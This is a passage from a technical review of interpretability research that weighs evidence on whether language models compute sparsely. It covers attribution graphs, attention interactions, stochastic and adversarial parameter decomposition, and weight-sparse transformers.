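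Lindsey and colleagues' findings on Claude 3.5 Haiku fit a dense computation better than a sparse one. They call the model's "massive complexity" their most consistent finding, even for simple prompts. Part of that complexity may come from split features, which multiply nodes and edges without adding steps to the computation. Nobody has run the joint deletion test on a model of that size.

### What frozen attention leaves out

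Freezing the attention patterns makes the graph's edges linear, but the graph then doesn't show why attention moved information from one token to another. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku continues the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph shows an edge from the first "Sally" to the output, but not why attention went to "Sally" rather than another word, which is the interesting part of the computation.

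Graphs for multiple-choice questions have the same problem. If the correct answer is B, the graph traces the output back to the letter B in the list of options but doesn't show how the model selected that option.

Attribution graphs also omit inactive features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for well-known people suppress features for being unable to answer a question. When the model answers, the suppressed features are off, so they do not appear in the graph. Researchers can find them by comparing prompts about known and unknown people, but only if they already suspect that something is missing.

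Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to attention. An attention head gives each pair of positions a score, which depends on the activations at the current position (the query) and at the earlier one (the key). If the activations are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\; \mathbf{f}_i^{T}\, W_{QK}\, \mathbf{f}_j$$

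Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the activations of features $i$ and $j$ at the query and key positions, $\mathbf{f}_i$ and $\mathbf{f}_j$ are their directions, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. The full formula also has terms for biases and reconstruction errors. With 100 active features at each position, one score has 10,000 feature pairs. The question of whether interactions are sparse therefore also applies to attention, where there are many more possible connections.

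The strongest pairs were often easy to interpret. In the "Aunt Sally" example, features at the second "Aunt" interacted with features that mark "Sally" as a name and, more specifically, as the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers suppressed the aunt-or-uncle features as inputs to the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and produced generic names for aunts. The multiple-choice heads responded to features for a correct answer, as Anthropic had suspected.

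To answer whether a banana is yellow, Claude 3.5 Haiku used two groups of attention heads, one that attended more when the object and the colour matched and one that attended more when they did not. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the inputs to these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". Unexpectedly, the model seemed not to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the one in the question.

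But attention was not especially sparse. The researchers had to change roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to control the "Sally" prediction. When they froze the attention of the other heads, less than half as many changes were enough, so some heads were probably compensating for others. In a similar prompt about "Aunt Mary Sue", several independent kinds of feature pair contributed to the same attention score. Kamath and colleagues call even their account of these pairs a dramatic oversimplification.

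The number of routes through attention heads between two layers grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. For this extension, Kamath and colleagues therefore put an SAE on the residual stream after every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. They can then assign each edge to particular heads, but edges through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied. Attention also depends on competition between positions, and the method does not automatically find the features that kept other positions from receiving more attention.

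Other work looks for simpler units inside attention. The Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability articles, describes multitoken transcoders, in which each latent has its own fixed mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. Kamath and colleagues also tried these, but the transcoders' errors accumulated across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) combines a sparse replacement for attention with transcoders in a two-layer model. It recovers a circuit for repeating earlier text, but the model was too limited to show much else. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits attention scores into contributions from interpretable features and measures how much of each score those features leave unexplained. A similar measurement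 for whole graphs would show how many feature pairs are enough to preserve a head's attention pattern when the rest are removed.

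## Decomposing the weights instead of the activations

A transcoder replaces an MLP with a component of a different form, so a graph of its latents may describe the replacement better than it describes the original model. Parameter decomposition instead divides the model's own weights into pieces and tries to identify which pieces the model needs on each input. Researchers at Apollo Research, some of whom later moved to Goodfire, developed three versions. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (January 2025) introduced an attribution-based method. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) made the method more stable and reduced the compute it needs. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, April 2026) added an adversarial test and applied the resulting method to a small language model.

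In that model, about 2% of the working pieces at each position are enough to keep much of the performance, so the model seems to use few pieces at a time. This doesn't show that each piece interacts with only a few others, and the evidence on that is much weaker.

### Conditions on the pieces

These methods treat all of a network's weights as one long vector and split it into vectors that sum to the original. There are infinitely many ways to do this, so the methods favor splits in which each vector is simple and the network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.

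A toy model of superposition shows what a good decomposition of the weights looks like. The model maps five features into two dimensions with a 2-by-5 matrix $W$. If only the third feature is present, only the third column of $W$ affects the result. The natural pieces are therefore five matrices that each keep one column of $W$ and set the others to zero. They sum to $W$, and only those whose features are present affect the result. Singular value decomposition could not find these five pieces, because $W$ has rank two and the decomposition would give at most two.

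The strictest condition, which the later two methods impose, is that one can remove any combination of the pieces the network does not need on a given input, wholly or partly, without changing the output. Removing them all together is a weak test because their effects can cancel. Suppose piece A adds 3 to an output and piece B subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so both seem unneeded. But removing either one alone shifts the output by 3, so under the stricter condition the network needs both.

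The same condition rules out lookup tables, such as a decomposition with a separate piece for every training text and one more piece that makes them all sum to the original weights. Each text would need only one piece, but the network's output for that text would be wrong if pieces for other texts were left partly on.

It should also let researchers combine explanations. If pieces 1 to 5 explain one text and pieces 4 to 9 explain another, a network made of pieces 1 to 9 should still handle both.

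### Attribution-based decomposition and its failures

In the attribution-based method, every piece is a complete set of weights for the network. At each training step, the method runs the network and uses gradients to estimate how much each piece contributed to the output. It keeps the pieces with the highest estimates, up to a fixed number per batch, and runs the network again with those alone. It then adjusts those pieces so that the second output better matches the first. Other loss terms keep the sum of all pieces equal to the original weights and push the selected pieces towards low rank.

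*Interpretability in Parameter Space* tests this on toy models whose correct decomposition the researchers thought they knew. With five features in two dimensions, the pieces pointed in almost exactly the right directions (average cosine similarity 0.998) but were about 11% too small. Training was "very brittle" in this case and needed a change to the attributions that did not help elsewhere. A version with 40 features in ten dimensions worked better.

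Another toy model computes $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons, so the functions must share neurons. The method found a piece for each function, but some pieces also computed part of a second function. When the researchers spread the 50 neurons over two layers, the method still worked but with more imperfections.

Bushnaq and colleagues later reported that the method recovered the right pieces only for a narrow range of settings, and that its users had to guess in advance how many pieces each input needs. It could not decompose the superposition model once they inserted an identity matrix in the middle, and it struggled with more than two layers. They also came to believe that one of its apparent successes was partly wrong. The older method had split the output matrix of the 50-neuron model into about 100 pieces, one per function, but the newer method found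 a single block of rank 50 that every input uses.

Memory was also an obstacle, since each piece is as large as the network. The language model decomposed in 2026 has about 28 million weights outside its embeddings, so 10,000 pieces of that size would require storing about 280 billion numbers.

### Random removals

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) saves memory by splitting each weight matrix into subcomponents of rank one:

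$$W \approx \sum_c \mathbf{u}_c\,\mathbf{v}_c^{T}$$

Each subcomponent reads one direction $\mathbf{v}_c$ from the matrix's input and writes one direction $\mathbf{u}_c$ to its output. A subcomponent of a 768-by-768 matrix consists of 1,536 numbers. A matrix can have more subcomponents than dimensions, which allows for superposition.

SPD also replaces the gradient estimates with actual removals. A small trained network predicts a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on each input, and SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by a mask

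$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. An importance of 1 keeps the subcomponent fully on, and an importance of 0 allows any strength from fully off to fully on. Training makes the masked network match the original's output while a penalty pushes the importances towards 0. High importances should therefore remain only where removal would do harm.

SPD decomposed all the toy models its predecessor had been tested on, as well as the two on which that predecessor had failed. In the superposition models, the directions it recovered were correct to three decimal places and the sizes were within about 3%. For the 2-by-2 identity matrix, SPD used two subcomponents and left the spare ones near zero, whereas a transcoder could keep splitting such a linear map into more specialised latents. In SPD's decomposition of the 50-neuron model, all 50 subcomponents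 of the output matrix are in use on every input. This is reassuring because a method that always reported sparse use would provide poor evidence that a network is sparse.

SPD's results for the two- and three-layer models depended on the random seed, and its penalty on importances needed tuning. Many subcomponents counted as important for a single input feature when the penalty was too weak. If it was too strong, the output matrix split into roughly one subcomponent per function and the reconstruction got worse. Bushnaq and colleagues found that this false splitting largely disappeared once they stopped the masks from going slightly below zero.

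In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Casper Christensen and Logan Riggs (2025) applied SPD to one layer of GPT2-small. They also used it on a toy transformer to identify induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated passage. But Bushnaq and colleagues point out that nobody had tested an SPD decomposition against the worst possible choice of removals. SPD failed this test when they tried it on language models, because removing certain supposedly unimportant subcomponents made the predictions worse than random.

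Random masks can easily miss such failures. Suppose 1,000 unimportant subcomponents each shift an output by 0.01, half of them up and half down, so their effects cancel. With random masks, the effects still mostly cancel, and the output typically shifts by about 0.09. Removing exactly the 500 subcomponents that lower the output would raise it by 5.

### Adversarial decomposition of a language model

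The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), searches during training for removals that harm the model's predictions. An optimiser repeatedly adjusts the masks to make the predictions as bad as possible, while training updates the subcomponents and their importances to limit the damage.

Requiring complete robustness would be too strict, however, because superposition leaves many small interference effects. These usually cancel, like the 1,000 shifts above, but an optimiser free to choose any masks could always make them add up. Bushnaq and colleagues want to penalise flaws that show up on many inputs, so they limit how closely the optimiser can fit its masks to one text. In evaluation the optimiser has to use the same masks for every text in a batch, and in training it carries them over from one batch to the next.

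VPD's loss has five terms:

- Adversarial reconstruction measures how far the predictions move from the original model's under the worst masks the optimiser has found.
- Stochastic reconstruction does the same for random masks, which protects average performance.
- Importance minimality penalises the sum of the importances, each raised to a power. The power falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, so the term comes to resemble a count.
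- Frequency minimality adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of tokens on which a subcomponent is important. It discourages subcomponents from doing two unrelated jobs. One that is important on 1,024 tokens in a batch costs about 10,240, while two that are important on 512 tokens each cost about 9,220 together.
- The last term shrinks the leftover, which is the difference between each matrix and the sum of its subcomponents. The leftover counts as one more removable piece, so that everything together still sums exactly to the original weights.

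Bushnaq and colleagues trained the language model, which has four layers and 67 million parameters, on a general collection of text. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices into a total of 38,912 subcomponents. About a quarter of these were alive, meaning their average importance exceeded one in a million.

| Layer | Alive subcomponents | Important at an average position | Share of those alive |
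|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 44.6 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 848 | 18.9 | 2.2% |
| 2 | 1,943 | 49.5 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 3,472 | 92.0 | 2.6% |
| Total | 9,972 | 205 | 2.1% |

The alive subcomponents are far from the whole of the weights. Layer 1's query matrix could have rank 768, but it has only 15 alive subcomponents. Unless the matrix is close to rank 15, much of it must lie in the dead subcomponents and the leftover, which are unnecessary on practically every input according to the decomposition. So we have to check how well the model works without the parts marked unimportant.

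| What stays on | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the leftover | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important subcomponents, with the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Importance above 0 only | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Importance above 0.1 only | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each subcomponent scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Importance above 0.5 only | 3.02 | 8.0% |

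The right-hand column gives the point in the original model's training at which it had the same loss. With only the important subcomponents, the model does about as well as it did 8 to 12% of the way through training. These percentages are low partly because late training lowers the loss very slowly and because the test removes subcomponents from all 24 matrices at once. In earlier work by another group, replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million latents gave a corresponding figure of 10%.

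Switching off the unimportant subcomponents raises the loss from 2.72 to 2.94, more than twice the increase that the LIB experiments allowed for a single step. Together these subcomponents evidently do something useful, so there seems to be a dense tail here too. Some of the increase may occur only because training rarely switched them all off at once. Bushnaq and colleagues say that including this case in the training loss would almost eliminate the gap, without showing that the decomposition had captured more of the model.

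Finally, although 205 subcomponents make a short list, deciding which ones matter is hard, and nobody has a short account of why those are the ones in use. VPD does this with an eight-layer transformer that reads all the model's activations at every position, including later ones. Judging by its listed dimensions, this transformer has roughly 540 million parameters, about 19 times as many as the weights it helps to explain.

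### How much robustness is enough?

The adversarial evaluation used 128 texts of 512 tokens and gave the optimiser different numbers of steps to find harmful masks.

| Optimisation steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8, so at 160 steps the predictions are far worse than uniform guessing. Interference noise is a less convincing explanation here than it would be for a single text, because the optimiser had to use the same masks for all 128 texts. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents clearly matter a great deal.

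Bushnaq and colleagues think decompositions can be made much more robust, but they have no settled view of how robust one needs to be. They suggest that it should survive the removals people are likely to make when they study or edit the model. That standard seems sensible for editing, but it is less helpful for deciding whether the 205 subcomponents fully account for the computation, since the answer changes with the number of optimisation steps and no particular number is obviously right.

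### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with per-layer and cross-layer transcoders trained on the same model, replacing all four MLPs at once. With each method's usual training objective, VPD raised the loss less than the transcoders did at a given sparsity. This held whether they measured sparsity by active units per module, active units per MLP or active parameters.

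But VPD learns to match the model's final predictions, whereas transcoders usually learn to match each layer's output. When the researchers trained the transcoders on the final predictions too, VPD's clear advantage disappeared. The results then depended on whether each transcoder received the model's real activations or activations containing errors from earlier transcoders.

| Method | Rise in loss in the setting used for training | Rise in loss in a different setting |
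|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders trained on real activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on activations with errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained one layer at a time | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99 |

VPD's rise was 0.32 to 0.42 in all the settings. The best transcoders beat it where training and testing matched, but most did far worse in the other settings. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that transcoders trained on the final predictions learn to compensate for one another's errors instead of imitating each MLP. Such unfaithfulness makes a sparse graph hard to trust, and VPD seems less prone to it.

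VPD also seems to avoid feature splitting. When the researchers varied the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a stricter definition than the one that gives 9,972), while the number of transcoder latents in use grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size. In another test, 57% of the latents in a small per-layer transcoder had more than one close match in a larger one, compared with 2.7% of VPD's subcomponents. The 2.7% figure is weaker evidence, because VPD's subcomponents often have no close match in another run.

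Different runs produce different subcomponents, which is a problem for any claim about connections. Across random seeds, the subcomponents' writing directions had an average best-match cosine similarity of 0.48, compared with 0.81 for per-layer transcoders trained in the usual way. For whole subcomponents, with reading and writing directions taken together, the average was 0.28. Random initial values would give 0.01, so the runs do have something in common. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, the number of connections could differ between decompositions, and one would have to count connections in several runs before attributing the number to the network.

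### Query-key pairs in layer 1

None of VPD's five loss terms penalises interactions between subcomponents. If 205 subcomponents are in use at a position, they form about 20,900 pairs, and nothing in the training stops a large share of those pairs from interacting.

Attention is the easiest place to look. Kamath and colleagues split attention scores into pairs of features, and one can also write a score as an exact sum over pairs of subcomponents. For one head,

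$$\text{score} = \sum_{c,c'} a_c\,\big(\mathbf{u}_c^{T} R_\tau\, \mathbf{u}_{c'}\big)\, b_{c'}$$

where $a_c$ says how strongly the current position activates query subcomponent $c$, and $b_{c'}$ how strongly the earlier position activates key subcomponent $c'$. The matrix $R_\tau$ rotates one vector relative to the other according to the distance $\tau$ between the positions, so a pair can matter at one distance and not at another.

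Layer 1 has 15 alive query subcomponents and 48 alive key subcomponents, or 720 possible pairs. Most subcomponents span several heads, so one pair can describe a behaviour that a head-by-head analysis would count several times.

One query subcomponent is important on 96.7% of tokens, and one key subcomponent on 99.8%. Their interaction is strongest at short distances and makes several heads attend to recent tokens. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had shown this pattern. Removing any other query subcomponent had no distinguishable effect on average attention.

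The same query subcomponent also interacts with a key subcomponent for punctuation, line breaks and some common joining words, which is important on 16% of tokens. This pair directs attention to the last boundary in the text, with each head covering a different range.

A more selective example is a query subcomponent that responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" in most sentences. It interacts mainly with two key subcomponents, one for "it" and one mostly for "there" and "here", and is usually important only when one of those words came earlier. In "she is", none of them is present, and removing the query subcomponent has no effect. This is close to what interaction sparsity should look like, although the detector is crude and sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence.

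However, Bushnaq and colleagues say that the vast majority of attention scores in this layer seem to involve at least one of the two almost-always-on subcomponents. Only 62 of the 720 pairs include either of them, so the important interactions may be concentrated in under 9% of the pairs. But of these two subcomponents, the query subcomponent has up to 48 partners and the key subcomponent has up to 15. The hypothesis that every feature has few connections would then hold for the typical subcomponent but not for the two that matter most often.

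The paper does not report how many pairs one could delete before the attention patterns or the predictions change. This would be straightforward to test, since deleting a pair means dropping one term from the sum. One would also want to run the test on another layer, because Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that their decomposition of layer 1 is "somewhat pathological".

### Six subcomponents or 150?

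To trace computation through the whole model, Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the subcomponents responsible for individual predictions. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They assigned new importances for this prompt and made them as small as possible while keeping "her" likely. In one version the optimiser also searched for harmful masks, and in the other it scaled each subcomponent by its importance.

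| Method of pruning | Subcomponents left | Probability of "her" with these alone | With the rest at random strengths | With the rest at harmful strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With harmful masks | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| Without them | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

The six subcomponents have roles that are easy to interpret. Four carry the information that the princess is female to the next position through the attention sublayer in layer 3, and two detect the verb "lost" and promote pronouns. The six also give the right answer for "The lady lost". Other parts of the model can easily override this circuit, even though it would be excellent by the usual standard. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six raise the probability of "her" without suppressing the routes that lead to other words. Pruning with random masks kept 14 subcomponents, which failed the adversarial test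 just as badly.

Another prompt shows how testing a small circuit can make a necessary step look unnecessary. The model has to close an angled bracket after "< u , v", and it gives the right symbol a probability of 0.547. Removing layer 1's attention output subcomponents at the last position from the full model lowers this to 0.015. Removing them from a pruned graph of 158 subcomponents leaves the probability at about 1.000 in the ordinary test, where everything outside the graph is off. If harmful masks are applied outside the graph instead, the probability falls to 0.021, close to the full model's 0.015. Someone who relied on the ordinary test would have wrongly concluded that the model did not need attention in layer 1.

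This casts some doubt on the small circuits found by other methods. Marks and colleagues, for example, set everything outside a circuit to its average value, which tests only one of many possible combinations of removals. Their circuits must also reproduce the strength of the model's preference, so they may be more robust than the six subcomponents. But nobody has tested them against harmful combinations of removals.

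On the other hand, 150 subcomponents may be too many. With only one prompt, the optimiser can fit its masks to that prompt's interference noise. Bushnaq and colleagues restrict it to subcomponents that were already important on the prompt, but this only partly prevents the problem. The graph for "The prince lost" has 160 subcomponents and includes 95 of the princess graph's 150 at the same positions. Much of the princess graph is therefore reproducible, at least between two very similar prompts.

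All these numbers count subcomponents, and the tests never remove individual connections between the subcomponents that remain. A graph of 150 nodes can have up to 11,175 edges. The bracket graph also contains a hub, an attention output subcomponent in layer 3, that connects strongly to many later nodes and seems to set the typical size of activations. Removing it almost entirely destroys the prediction, while removing the other attention output subcomponents in that layer has little effect.

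### Interactions inside the MLPs

The edges in these graphs come from gradients, multiplied by the activation and importance of the earlier subcomponent. They estimate how strongly one subcomponent influences another on one prompt, but not what function connects them. If a later subcomponent has an edge of 2 from each of two earlier ones, it might add their activations, or it might respond only when both are active. One cannot calculate the model's output from the graph alone, and Bushnaq and colleagues accept that this makes their explanations incomplete.

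Most of the difficulty is in the MLPs. If several subcomponents of an MLP's first matrix write to the same neuron, the neuron's nonlinear response depends on all of them together. In principle, every subcomponent of the second matrix could depend on a complicated combination of all the active subcomponents of the first.

Bushnaq and colleagues expect the actual interactions to be simpler. A circuit for recalling a city and a circuit for adding months would spoil each other's results if they interacted, so training should prevent them from interacting. They also suspect that subcomponents would be hard to remove separately if many of them interacted, so VPD may indirectly favour simple interactions.

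Their preliminary check gives each pair of subcomponents in the first matrix a score:

$$I_{cc'} = \frac{\sum_i |u_{ic}|\,|u_{ic'}|}{\sum_i u_{ic}^2}\;\times\;\frac{\sum_t h_{tc}\,h_{tc'}}{\sum_t h_{tc}^2}$$

Here $u_{ic}$ is the weight with which subcomponent $c$ writes to neuron $i$, and $h_{tc}$ is the size of its activation on token $t$ multiplied by its importance. The first factor measures whether the two subcomponents write to the same neurons, and the second measures whether they are in use on the same tokens. Each subcomponent scores 1 with itself.

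In layer 0, most scores are much smaller than 1. Many of the large ones link subcomponents that tend to be important together. Others involve a few subcomponents that interact with nearly everything, like the hubs in attention. Layer 1 has particularly many interactions, which is one reason the researchers distrust its decomposition.

The low scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the measure mixes sparse use with sparse interaction. For example, suppose two subcomponents have weights spread over all the neurons in independent normal distributions of equal scale. The first factor is then about 0.64, because the formula uses absolute values. If each subcomponent is important on a random 2% of tokens, with equal activations, the second factor is 0.02 and the score is about 0.013. But whenever both are in use, they affect the same neurons about equally. A matrix full of small scores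 could therefore come from a network in which every pair interacts strongly but few pairs are ever in use together.

Calculating the second factor only over tokens on which both subcomponents are important would separate the two explanations. One could then shuffle each subcomponent's weights among the neurons to see how much overlap to expect by chance. Measuring how much an interaction matters to the output would still require removing it and running the model.

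## Language models trained with nearly all weights set to zero

The methods described so far look for sparse connections in networks whose training allowed dense ones. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead trained small language models in which up to 999 of every 1,000 weights are exactly zero. These models show what sparse computation looks like and what its drawbacks are, but they are only indirect evidence about ordinary networks.

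### Keeping only the largest weights

The models are GPT-2-style transformers that predict Python code. Most have eight layers and a residual stream of width 2,048. After every training step, Gao and colleagues set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. Over the first half of training, they reduce the share of entries they keep from 100% to its final value, about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A weight set to zero at one step can become nonzero again later, because the optimiser still computes updates for it.

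Embeddings and biases are sparse too. The main exception is a dense table that adjusts each prediction based only on the latest token, so that the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens commonly follow each other. At most about a quarter of the activations at each point in a layer can be nonzero.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the goal as a network with many more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections. A neuron with few weights can still depend on many others. For example, if it reads five residual channels (single coordinates of the residual stream) and 20 earlier neurons write to each, it has five incoming weights but depends on up to 100 earlier neurons. The short post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* states that sparse weights imply sparse connections between features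 if the neurons and residual channels are the features. Gao and colleagues report that their models meet this condition only in part, because the models still spread some concepts over several nodes that also have other functions.

### Circuits for 20 Python tasks

The group wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must follow a variable name with ".add" if the variable is a set and "+=" if it is a string.

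For each task, they trained a mask that removes as many nodes as possible while keeping the task loss at 0.15, which means the geometric mean of the right answer's probability is about 86%. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. The mask is the same for all prompts and token positions. An edge is any nonzero weight between two remaining nodes.

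Gao and colleagues set each removed node to its average value over the model's training text. This is a harder test than the one Marks and colleagues used for agreement circuits, where the averages came from the task's own sentences. Gao and colleagues note that comparing paired prompts would miss part of the circuit in the task with sets and strings. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so swapping activations between them would never reveal the part that copies the name.

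The circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss, and the ratio was similar at every level of task performance. The circuits were also necessary for the task, since performance collapsed when the researchers removed a circuit's nodes and left the rest of the model intact.

The simplest circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, closes strings. In the first MLP, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string, where it determines whether the closing mark is single or double.

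Four components perform most of this computation: the two neurons, a query-key channel and a value channel. They have 41 edges in the whole network, 9 of which are in the circuit. The 41 edges include every connection these components can use on any input, so this count bears much more directly on the hypothesis than a count of the edges used on one task or prompt. The reported counts for two other circuits are similar.

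| Task | Main components | Their edges to the whole network | Edges per component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 4 | 41 | 10 |
| Tracking a variable's type | 7 | 100 | 14 |
| Counting nested brackets | 6 | 283 | 47 |

The bracket circuit also has 59 less important components with another 1,217 edges. Gao and colleagues think someone who didn't know the task in advance could understand the string circuit but would find the other two difficult. They chose all three for their apparent simplicity and spent about a day on each, so the typical circuit is probably messier.

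The bracket circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted from this that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The full sparse model did make these mistakes, and so did dense models of similar ability. The two kinds of model may use a similar algorithm, but any model that averages in this way would fail on long lists, whether its connections were sparse or dense.

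### Pruning can change what a circuit does

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The three sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on two of three tasks. On the third task, only two of them did, and by a smaller margin.

The pruned circuits did not always work like the model they came from. One task used prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the next word should be "him". A circuit can get this right by choosing the pronoun that matches the first name's gender or the one opposite to the second name's gender. The full model was right on 81% of prompts where both names had the same gender, so it could not have been relying on the second method. But Drori pruned the model using only prompts with names of opposite genders, and many of the resulting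 circuits nearly always failed when the genders matched.

Pruning even produced a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to predict "is" after sentences about male names and "when" after sentences about female ones. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing between "he" and "she". Pruning also changed what some nodes in other circuits responded to.

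These failures may be less common in Gao and colleagues' circuits. Drori set removed nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, but now suspects that setting them to their averages would have been more faithful, though it would take about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. Gao and colleagues used averages and checked their hand-analysed circuits with further interventions, but they too say that their test does not prove faithfulness.

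The 41 edges of the string circuit come directly from the model's weights, so a flawed pruning method does not make the model's connections less sparse. To test whether such connections are understandable to people, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed single nonzero MLP weights and had a language model write a short rule describing the texts on which each removal mattered. A weight passed if its rule also held reliably on new text.

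| Model | Nonzero weights that passed |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 0.4% |

Sparse training helps, but no short rule passes for 85% of the sampled nonzero weights in the best model. Many of these weights hardly affect the predictions. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models have a short rule that passes.

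### What the dense circuits were measured in

The 16-fold difference may reflect the choice of basis rather than denser computation in dense models. Gao and colleagues pruned each model in its own neurons and channels, which may be the wrong basis for a dense model. In an ordinary transformer, one can rotate the residual stream and adjust the weights to compensate with little or no change to the output, so there is no strong reason for features to line up with channels. In a sparse model, the same rotation would replace zeros with nonzero weights, so sparse training pushes features to line up with channels.

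For example, suppose one neuron passes a feature to one later neuron. If the feature lies along a single channel, the path has two edges. If it is spread over all 128 channels of Drori's dense model, the path has 256 edges, even though the interaction between the two neurons is just as sparse.

The choice of units can easily make this much difference, as Arora and colleagues found when they switched from MLP outputs to hidden neurons. Gao and colleagues already use hidden neurons, but their circuits also include the residual channels that those neurons read from and write to.

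The method of counting edges also favours sparse models. It removes nodes and then counts every nonzero weight between the rest. If ten neurons and ten channels remain in a dense model, the circuit has 100 edges between them, even if most are weak. A sparse model in which a tenth of these weights are nonzero would have only ten. This can't explain the whole difference, because Drori counted nodes instead of edges and still usually found smaller circuits in the sparse models. A fairer comparison would also prune weak edges from the dense model, and would describe it with dictionary latents or parameter subcomponents. Until someone does this, the 16-fold figure mainly shows that sparse models are easier to read when the units are individual neurons and channels.

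### Reading the cost of sparsity

When Gao and colleagues set more weights to zero without changing a model's width, its circuits became smaller but its predictions got worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. They had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and a year later the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still described this as challenging.

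Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. One explanation is that ordinary models get some of their ability from dense interactions, which sparse models lack. Another is that current methods of training sparse models are inefficient.

The extra compute is weak evidence for dense interactions. Graphics processors are fastest on full blocks of numbers, so in practice they multiply by the zeros as well. With 1 weight in 1,000 nonzero, 99.9% of those multiplications are by zero, which could account for much of the extra compute. Gao and colleagues also report that many neurons stop activating during training, and they believe their method is inefficient at finding the best weights to keep. Better training might solve these problems, but Gao and colleagues expect hardware to remain less efficient for scattered weights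 than for full matrices.

The loss in prediction quality is also ambiguous, because setting more weights to zero at a fixed width leaves fewer nonzero weights, and a dense model with fewer weights would get worse too. The widening experiment is more informative because it keeps the number of nonzero weights constant. If good predictions required dense interactions, spreading the same number of nonzero weights over more neurons should have made predictions worse, but it improved them over the range tested.

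A sparse model has less room for features to overlap (superposition), so it may need to be much wider than a dense one to hold the same features, even if those features have equally few connections in both models. This may explain part of the sparse model's disadvantage without any dense interactions between features. In a related case, Korznikov and colleagues found that making MLPs moderately wider could make up for extremely sparse neuron activations, though the MLPs' weights were dense.

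### Making a trained model sparse

Researchers can also start from a dense model and remove connections. If the model keeps its abilities, those connections were not necessary for them, although the dense model may have been using them.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replaced each of the 48 attention and MLP weight matrices in GPT-2 Small with the product of two sparse matrices. This left 26.8 million nonzero weights, about 32% of the original number. The model had a loss of 3.90, which fell to 3.44 after they retrained the nonzero values. A model trained to be sparse from the start, with the same number of nonzero weights, reached 3.45.

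The conversion took 20.6 million tokens, compared with 2.9 billion for the model trained from the start. The smaller figure leaves out GPT-2's original training text, so the comparison is not strong evidence that sparse training is inefficient. The result does show that a dense model can be made moderately sparse with little further training. A share of 32% is still far from 1 in 1,000, however, and the product of two sparse matrices can be dense.

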